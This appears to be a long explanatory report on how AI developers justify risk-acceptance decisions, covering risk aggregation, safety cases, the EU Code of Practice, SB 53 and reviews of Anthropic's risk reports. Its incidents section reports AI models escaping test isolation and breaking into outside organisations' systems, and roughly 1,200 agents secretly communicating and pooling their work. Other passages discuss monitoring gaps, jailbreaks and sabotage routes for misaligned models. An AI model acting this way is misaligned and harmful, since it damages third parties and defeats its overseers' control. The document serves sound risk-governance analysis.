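Changing one input at a time misses errors that have a common cause. If the capability tests underestimated the model, the estimates for all three steps are probably too low. If each chance is a quarter higher than the developer thinks, the added risk is 0.0107, which exceeds the limit even though no input came close to its own critical value. The developer should therefore also consider each premise and change, at the same time, every input that would be wrong if that premise were false.

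### Adding up the risks

So far, the developer has assumed that one scenario accounts for nearly all the risk. Suppose instead that its list contains five scenarios, each with a residual risk of 0.005. Each is within the limit of 0.01, but together they add 0.025 attacks per year, two and a half times what the developer accepts. To bring the total to 0.01, the safeguards would have to stop 98% of attempts. Showing this would take 149 trials without a failure instead of 59.

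Medians, unlike means, can't simply be added. If each of five scenarios has an 80% chance of adding nothing and a 20% chance of adding 0.005, the medians are all zero and sum to zero, but the mean total is 0.005.

Percentiles of the total depend on whether the scenarios share a cause. In this example, the 95th percentile of the total is 0.015 if the five chances are independent, but 0.025 if one universal jailbreak would make all five scenarios dangerous at once. A developer that uses a percentile rule therefore has to know which scenarios depend on the same safeguards.

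Adding risks together is harder when the harms differ in kind, such as deaths, financial losses and violations of rights. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and often don't explain how to judge the total. A weighted sum is one option, though someone has to choose the weights. Another is a principle from existing risk standards called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk is acceptable if the organisation has reduced other risks by at least as much. An AI developer could use this to argue that its model's risks are acceptable because the model helps defenders more than attackers. This may sometimes be true, but the developer would have to estimate the benefit as carefully as the harm, and it has an incentive to overestimate the benefit.

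### The example's verdict

With one dominant scenario, the mean of 0.0056 meets the first part of the developer's rule, but the highest estimate of 0.011 does not meet the second, so the developer cannot yet release the model to everyone. It has three options.

The developer can set a stricter mitigation objective. Under the highest estimate, the unrestricted model would add 0.22 attacks per year, so the safeguards would have to stop about 95.5% of attempts to meet the limit exactly, or 96.4% to also keep the reserve for unforeseen scenarios. The required number of trials without a failure rises from 59 to 65 for 95.5% and to 81 for 96.4%. Meeting the stricter objective takes fairly little extra work if the safeguards are already that good, but a stricter filter will also refuse more legitimate requests.

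The developer can collect more evidence. The high estimate came from an expert who thought attackers would get back in while the company was rebuilding its systems. If attackers never get back in, the other experts' estimates imply an added risk of about 0.004. The total stays below 0.008 as long as attackers get back in after no more than about 55% of attacks. The developer can therefore say before running its exercises which result would show whether the risk is within tolerance.

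The developer can also restrict the release. Suppose identity checks block half of the criminals who would otherwise have tried to use the model. The highest estimate of added risk is then 0.0055, which is within the limit even with the reserve. This depends on the checks working, and some criminals will buy or steal accounts from verified customers.

The developer first restricts access to protect people while it runs the exercises. It will open the model to everyone if the exercises lower the upper estimate or the safeguards pass the longer test at 96.4%. This conditional decision is better than a plain yes or no.

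### The acceptance rule in the EU Code of Practice

The EU formally requires companies that accept its Code of Practice to make this kind of judgement. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the duty in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. The chairs who drafted the chapter wrote that they meant it for only about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

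Measure 4.1 requires a company to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, it normally has to define measurable capability tiers, and it can add risk estimates or measurements of how the model tends to behave. It must justify why these criteria keep both each risk and the overall risk acceptable. A company that checks its five scenarios only separately therefore hasn't met the measure.

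The company must also include a safety margin, which has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers didn't bring out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets around them, switches them off or turns them against their purpose.

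The reference to past accuracy is especially useful. If a developer's last three risk estimates each turned out to be a third too low, the next one needs a margin of at least that size. The developer can set that margin only if it has kept its old estimates and compared them with what happened. Forgotten scenarios aren't among the examples, but the general wording about an assessment's limitations is broad enough to include them.

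Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or soon won't be, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment before going ahead. The fictional developer's 95% objective stops being sufficient once an unrestricted model would add 0.20 attacks per year, so if the developer expects an update to reach that level next month, it has to respond now.

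The code leaves the hardest choices to the companies, including what tolerance to set and whether to compare a mean or a percentile with it. It also allows a risk estimate to be a single word, such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore apply the same measures to the same model, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply. Of the code's provisions, the margin would change current practice most, since Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out.

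### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues point by point that its system is safe enough for a particular setting, and backs each point with evidence. In the fictional example, the claim about 0.01 attacks is at the top, and the five premises are smaller claims below it, each with its evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is enough. The setting is part of the claim, so a safety case for verified customers doesn't cover a release to everyone.

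This arrangement makes the weakest part easy to find and shows how demanding the claim is. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. To have 95% confidence in all of them, the developer needs 99% confidence in each. The safety margin makes the claim somewhat less demanding, because one premise can be slightly wrong without pushing the risk over the limit.

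Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted safety cases for particular risks. Some researchers want developers to go further and argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a set threshold for as long as a model is in use. Little guidance exists yet on how to use the results of a risk analysis in such an argument. Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases suit AI. Engineers developed them for mature technologies whose dangers they understood, and a well-organised argument can create a false sense of safety if nobody has identified the worst dangers.

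Another objection is that a safety case encourages a team to look for supporting evidence. Even without lying, a team whose task is to show that a model is safe will run the tests it expects to pass and explain away results that don't fit. For example, it could report the five experts' estimates as "a central estimate of 0.005, well within tolerance" and put the 0.011 figure in an appendix.

The usual reply is independent challenge. The developer asks someone outside the team to show that the claim is false, and gives them the data and time to do it. In the example, a challenger would start with the inputs that can change the verdict and ask why the developer used ten attempts and not 23. The developer then has to answer each objection in writing or change its conclusion. This works only if the challengers can see the unfavourable results and their objections can delay a release. Otherwise,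 their involvement mainly makes the argument look better than it is. Even good challengers may overlook the same scenarios as the developer, so independent challenge is a better answer to the objection about one-sided evidence than to the one about unknown dangers.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

Such premises have failed in two sets of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was using environments meant to keep its models off the internet to test how well several of them could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

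OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. An outside company's test environment had internet access by mistake, and neither company had noticed, so these models didn't have to break out.

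In both cases, the test environment was assumed to be isolated but was not. The incidents are also relevant to the other premises.

Many threat scenarios begin when a criminal gets access to a released model. Here the harm began during the tests meant to make the release safe, a scenario that was missing or underrated. Anthropic acknowledges that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk, and that developers need to change how they model such threats.

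The capability tests could also have underestimated the models, because a test of a single agent wouldn't have measured what agents can do together. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have worked separately, had discovered a way to communicate. OpenAI says that by pooling their work, the agents got well beyond what any one of them might have achieved.

The safeguards didn't cover the place where the harm occurred. Both companies had switched off or left out some of the protections in customers' versions because the tests had to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later found that its production setup could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test. Safeguards' coverage matters as much as their strength. If they reduce the risk of a run 100-fold but one run in ten lacks them, the overall reduction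 is only about ninefold.

Monitoring should reveal when conditions change, but it was too weak or came too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Anthropic found its incidents only after reviewing 141,006 runs, six of which were involved, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either, so an absence of complaints is poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

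The incidents reveal little about expert estimates of individual steps, the remaining premise.

Both companies then reassessed. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When it is uncertain whether an alarm is real, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

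Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this work with new monitoring and stricter isolation, but some training environments remained paused. It also planned an independent review with METR.

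These steps resemble the restrictions, added safeguards and reassessment that Measure 4.2 requires. Under the code, serious incidents with similar models at other companies may also be a reason for a company to re-examine its framework, and Anthropic's review shows why. But neither company's announcement compares the remaining risk with a numerical tolerance, so readers can see that the safeguards have improved but not whether they are now sufficient.

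OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, independently investigate the Hugging Face attack. When METR pointed out that the data it had received were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set, which METR believes greatly improved the report. However, Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's redactions removed important information and that the investigation's scope did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's own report.

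The fictional developer's tolerance covers attacks by any of its models, including ones it hasn't released, so it adds its own testing to the list of scenarios and counts the risk from every run without safeguards towards the 0.01.

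## Documenting the justification in an annex

The fictional developer has decided to offer its model only to verified customers for now. Its reasons are spread across a spreadsheet, a log of jailbreak trials, five experts' notes and the minutes of a meeting. If the person who built the spreadsheet leaves, nobody may be able to explain why the safeguards have to stop 95% of attempts rather than 90%. The developer therefore collects its reasons in an annex to its framework, with one entry for each risk scenario. Each entry explains why the capability threshold and the mitigation objective together keep the risk within the tolerance.

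### Why the justification gets its own document

A framework should be short because employees, customers and regulators all have to read it, but the reasons behind it are usually long. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that use it. The analysis covered only one kind of risk from one model, but it took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers several kinds of risk, is 186 pages long, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

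The justification is also more technical than the policy, and parts of it, such as detailed attack scenarios, are unsafe to publish.

Another reason to use an annex is that estimates change with every round of tests, while the tolerance should stay the same. If a company keeps both in one document, readers can easily miss a change to the tolerance among the routine updates. But the policy may change as often as the justification. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and by the end of August it had published two of its regular Risk Reports.

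No rule requires an annex. The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all let companies put their reasoning elsewhere, and the leading developers do. The two appendices in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contain commitments that depend on competitors and notes on the old safety levels. Anthropic puts its reasoning about particular models in Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. OpenAI publishes system cards, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra, and under its Preparedness Framework, staff also write internal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. xAI also reports test results in system cards.

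A system card usually describes one model at its release. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and some internal ones, and assesses overall risk, so it is better suited to a company-wide tolerance. An annex can serve the same purpose as a separate report if each version of the policy cites the matching version of the justification. Otherwise, a company could relax a threshold but keep the justification written for the stricter one.

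### A filled-in entry

An entry should let a stranger redo the calculation and recognise when it is out of date. Here is the fictional developer's entry for its main scenario:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tolerance | All our models together may add at most 0.01 attacks a year that cost over $500 million, compared with the tools available on 1 January 2026. The listed scenarios may use 0.008 of this. |
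| Scenario | A criminal group breaks into a large company's network, reaches the central systems and backups, and disables them. |
| Capability threshold | The model solves 40% of our 400 network exercises, or adds over 0.004 attacks a year when we estimate all the steps together. The current model exceeds it. |
| Mitigation objective | Safeguards stop 95% of attempts. They had no failures in 59 independent trials. |
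| Estimates with the unrestricted model (plausible range) | Attempts per year: 10 (5 to 23). Breaking in: 0.3 (0.2 to 0.4). Reaching the central systems: 0.4 (0.3 to 0.6). Causing the damage: 0.11 (0.05 to 0.20). |
| Baseline without the model | 0.02 attacks a year |
| Experts and rationales | Five experts, whom we chose ourselves. Their full rationales are attached. |
| Dissent | One expert gave the last step 0.20 because attackers may get back in during the recovery. The others assumed that they can't. |
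| Residual risk | Open release: 0.0056 attacks a year (0.002 to 0.011). Verified customers only: 0.0028 (0.001 to 0.0055), if identity checks stop half of the criminals. We haven't tested the checks. |
| Sensitivity | In an open release with 0.10 for the last step, the risk reaches 0.01 if attempts double to 20 a year, the last step rises to 0.18, or the safeguards fail 10% of the time. |
| Decision | Verified customers only. We will reconsider if recovery exercises lower the highest estimate, or if the safeguards pass 81 trials without a failure. |
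| The conclusion lapses if | Attempts exceed 12 a year, a universal jailbreak works for 10 days, we upgrade the model or its tools, or we find any customer traffic that bypasses the filters. |
| Owner and date | Head of cyber safeguards, 5 October 2026. Next review by 5 January 2027. |
| Change record | Version 1.0 proposed an open release. Version 1.1 limits access because the highest expert estimate exceeded the tolerance. |

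A reader can reproduce the central estimate of 0.0028 by multiplying the four inputs, subtracting the baseline, taking the 5% that gets past the safeguards, and halving the result for the identity checks.

The same reader can see where the entry is weak. The halving depends on untested checks, and the developer chose the experts. The ranges for residual risk reflect only the disagreement about the last step, with every other input held at its central value.

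The field listing conditions that would invalidate the conclusion is easy to leave out because none of them has been met on the day of the decision. Without it, someone at the developer would have to notice that circumstances had changed and then persuade colleagues that the change mattered. With the conditions in writing, the owner has to reopen the entry once the estimated number of attempts passes 12, even if everyone would prefer to wait.

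The tolerance covers all the developer's risks together, so the annex also needs a page that adds up the entries. For example, if the chance of theft were 5% per year, theft and misuse would together add about 0.0083 attacks a year. This exceeds the 0.008 available to the listed scenarios, even though neither entry exceeds it alone.

### How the entry differs from a risk register

Campos and colleagues want developers to keep a risk register, a continuously updated list of every identified risk that all employees can consult. They suggest six fields for each risk, which the fictional developer could fill in like this:

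| Register field | Fictional content |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | Head of cyber safeguards |
| Risk level before and after mitigation | 0.112 and 0.0028 attacks a year |
| Key risk indicators | Share of exercises solved, serious attempts per year |
| Mitigation status and key control indicators | Safeguards met the 95% objective in 59 trials |
| Mapping between the two kinds of indicator | Above 40% of exercises, safeguards must stop 95% of attempts, which leaves 0.0056 in an open release |
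| Action plan | Recovery exercises by November, longer safeguard test by December |

The register is better for managing the risk from day to day because an engineer can see who is responsible, what is unfinished and when it is due. The annex entry has no action plan, although its conditions for an open release could become one.

The register doesn't have fields for the experts, their reasons, dissent, ranges or the conditions under which the conclusion lapses. Someone who reads "0.0028" there can't tell whether it came from a careful study or a guess. Campos and colleagues separately ask developers to document the methods, experts and scenarios behind their risk models and to share this with relevant stakeholders, so they don't intend the register to contain the whole justification. The simplest arrangement is to cite the supporting annex entry, with its version, on each line of the register.

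The suggested risk level also covers only the company's riskiest model. This would mislead the fictional developer, whose tolerance covers all its models combined. If two models each added 0.006 attacks a year, the register would list 0.006, while the total would be up to 0.012.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's Code of Practice divides the justification between two documents. Under Measure 1.1, a company's framework must describe and justify its criteria for accepting risk, including its capability tiers, and outline the safeguards required at each tier. Measure 1.3 requires every update to include a changelog that states what changed and why, with a version number and date. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI, unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming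 it.

The argument about a particular model goes into a Model Report, which Commitment 7 requires before the model reaches the market. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and explain its safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. The fictional entry covers most of this, but the developer would have to add who made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The AI Office sees the whole Model Report, while the public may get only a summary.

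California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally, as Stelling and colleagues point out. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may remove sensitive passages, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as that is safe, and keep the full text for five years.

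SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its justification for the change within 30 days, but it has no similar requirement for the original choice. A company could therefore publish an arbitrary threshold of 60% on some test and would have to give reasons only if it later moved the threshold to 70%. The EU's Code is stronger here because it requires companies to justify the criteria themselves. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a Californian company violating its own framework. A vague framework makes this harder to settle.

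New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These laws build on the companies' own frameworks, which may be why they regulate the published policy more closely than the calculations behind it.

A company can meet these duties with several documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while a separate compliance framework covers the legal definition in SB 53. A reader who wants to know which risks Anthropic accepts may have to compare the policy, the compliance framework, the latest Risk Report and the system cards.

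### What a good change record looks like

Anthropic has kept a public, dated history of its policy since 2023, with marked-up comparisons for most of the recent updates. In the October 2024 entry, the company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The entry gives readers enough information to question whether a three-day delay justified doubling the interval.

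Other entries are less informative. In May 2025, Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a minor revision. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the company's Level 3 security had to withstand, whereas the previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. A developer that faces insider theft might not consider this change minor. The record would be more useful if each entry also showed whether the change made the policy stricter or looser and how much it changed the estimated risk.

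Corrections to the evidence matter as much as changes to the policy. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later, the company clarified that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The difference was important for readers who relied on that monitoring, but without the changelog they would have found it only by comparing the two versions line by line.

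### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on the method of Campos and colleagues. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

One criterion rates companies on the justification an annex is meant to provide, namely that their pairs of capability thresholds and mitigation objectives keep the remaining risk below their tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, which on this scale means a moderate treatment with important gaps. It had explained some of its security levels, for example by arguing that someone who stole a very capable model could use it to develop even more powerful ones. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less.

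The companies also offered little evidence that their safeguards work as well as required. None scored above 25% for their evidence on safeguards against misuse. Amazon scored 50% for its evidence on security because it checks some of its security measures with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified.

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 51% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. This figure is probably too low. It is an average across four areas, and their tables list 28% for risk analysis, which is the same as OpenAI's own score in that area. Several companies beat OpenAI on individual criteria there, so combining the best practices must produce a higher score. Meta's score in this area also differs between the paper's text, where it is 30%, and the tables, where it is consistently 27%.

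The scores cover what companies wrote down, which can differ from what they do. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company could also keep excellent internal records and still score low. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could raise its score by writing more.

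The results also depend on what the assessors chose to read. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues give them 20% and 21%. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic, Meta and xAI have since replaced the frameworks that were scored (Anthropic's was version 2.2), so the ranking shouldn't be used to compare the companies today.

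The assessment is a good example of a documented justification. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues published the score, the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore point to the sentence it thinks is wrong. The published material runs to more than 100,000 words and covers roughly 100 pages of frameworks.

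### Following the argument in Anthropic's reports

In February 2026, Anthropic published the first Risk Report under its new policy. One part argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) published two versions of an outside review of this part on 8 May. One version assessed the report as it stood in late April, and the other allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make.

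According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's argument went roughly like this:

1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research on AI.
2. AI research is an early proxy for other dangerous fields, so the model can't automate those either.
3. Without full automation, the risk is very low.

METR found problems with each step. The evidence for the first step came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% had to give the same answer, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the chance was very low.

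The result wasn't unanimous at first either, since five employees gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them, concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could correct overestimates of the risk but not underestimates. The survey also asked about abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

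Anthropic gave no explicit argument for the second step, although METR thinks the step is probably correct. The third step did not account for the danger from partial automation. Progress could still accelerate dramatically if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but the documented reasons didn't support it. A company that learns only that its conclusion was right has no reason to fix the survey, and the same survey could give false reassurance about a more capable model.

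The August report breaks its argument into much smaller pieces. In the part on misaligned models, Anthropic describes eight routes to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or tampering with the training data of later models. It separates misalignment it has already observed from hidden misalignment, and multiplies factors such as how likely each kind is and how likely the harm is to escape its countermeasures. The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models probably can't undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If this claim is wrong, the absence of observed sabotage provides little reassurance. This level of detail is an improvement on a bare verdict because critics can see which claim to examine first.

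But Anthropic expresses most of the factors in words. It considers severe, pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks it "somewhat likely" that it would prevent the resulting harm. Suppose these mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of misalignment and a 1 in 5 chance that the countermeasures fail. The product is 1 in 5,000. If they mean 1 in 50 and 1 in 3, the product is 1 in 150, more than 30 times as high. The words fit both readings, so they don't give a single number to compare with a tolerance.

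Anthropic's policy promises to assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, but doesn't state a probability of catastrophe that the company would refuse to accept. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly, and without a stated tolerance, readers couldn't tell from the rating whether it should have been. In the fictional example, a rise from 0.0028 to 0.009 would automatically reopen the decision.

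So a reader can trace much of the reasoning in these reports from the evidence to the verdict, but can't trace the verdict back to a risk tolerance, because the reports don't set one.

### Confidentiality and outside review

The fictional developer publishes most of its entry, including the tolerance, the estimates and the dissenting figure. It withholds the successful jailbreaks, the details of the network exercises and the experts' names, and it marks each omission and gives the reason. The independent institute that chooses the developer's next panel sees the full entry.

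Anthropic has adopted several of these practices. It promises to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report and, where possible, to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, which makes it harder to mislead the public without an employee noticing. However, readers still can't tell what some of the gaps contain. For example, the table of contents of the February report lists an appendix without even its title.

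The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much readers can't see. METR found no specific redactions to comment on in the part it reviewed, yet the argument relied heavily on the staff survey, internal tests and internal monitoring, none of which the public could inspect. By contrast, in its earlier review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version. Readers can at least ask about a marked redaction. When a company summarises evidence without publishing it, they may not realise how much they are taking on trust.

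Anthropic's policy requires full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's redactions are so extensive that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusion. The company's leadership, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the redactions go that far. The trust, which is separate from the board and oversees the company's mission, can also request a review in other cases. Limiting the requirement to models that have crossed the AI research threshold seems too narrow. If redactions keep the public from judging an argument about biological weapons, the case for an outside reviewer is just as strong, even if the model hasn't crossed that threshold.

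Reviewers also need the freedom to publish criticism. In spring 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review. It didn't veto the review or remove anything from it, and METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed a veto. METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. For full reviews under its current policy, Anthropic promises that reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them. It also rules out reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic.

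Even a candid review can come too late. METR began its review on 6 March and published it about nine weeks later. By then, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's conclusion explicitly doesn't cover. The policy now asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, which helps but leaves them little time to check a 186-page report.

### When the decision comes first

A thorough annex entry can make a bad decision harder to challenge. If managers have already promised customers a release date, their staff can write a long, well-organised entry to justify that date, with ranges, rationales and a paragraph on uncertainty. It will look much like an honest entry. Its length also discourages critics, who have to find the weak assumption among hundreds of sound ones.

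The order of steps in Anthropic's policy increases this danger. Company experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide what to do. They have to share it with the board and the trust only after this, and a full outside review starts within a week of their sharing it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback earlier, and wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board sees the report. Until it does, outside reviewers will mostly comment on decisions the company has already made. The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

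Developers can reduce the pressure by writing the file when nothing depends on it. Anthropic (2025) described its pilot report as "not currently load-bearing", because Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold that would have required one. The company published it with reviews by METR and by an internal team that tests its alignment work. The pilot was good practice for harder cases, but it can't show how the company would behave if a review threatened a release. Campos and colleagues suggest doing most of the risk work before the final training run, when there is no release deadline to protect. The fictional developer could write the tolerance, scenario, acceptance rule and lapse conditions then, leaving only the test results for later.

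An outsider can use the dates in the change record to check whether the developer wrote its acceptance rule before it received the experts' estimates. If it wrote the rule in March and received the estimates in September, it can't have chosen the rule to fit them. If both carry the same date, a reviewer should ask for earlier drafts.

A company's entries over several years are also evidence of whether the process affects its decisions. If it has written twenty and none of them delayed a release, tightened a safeguard or lowered an earlier verdict, either its models were always far below the limit or it wrote the entries after making the decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, in its August report, the company disclosed that it had left these filters off for eleven months and lowered a safety verdict it had given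 itself in February, which clearly counts in its favour. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose, though he added that this assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst of it.

The fictional developer's record contains one such case so far, the withdrawn proposal for an open release. The developer keeps both versions of the entry in the annex, with the names of the people who argued for the first version.
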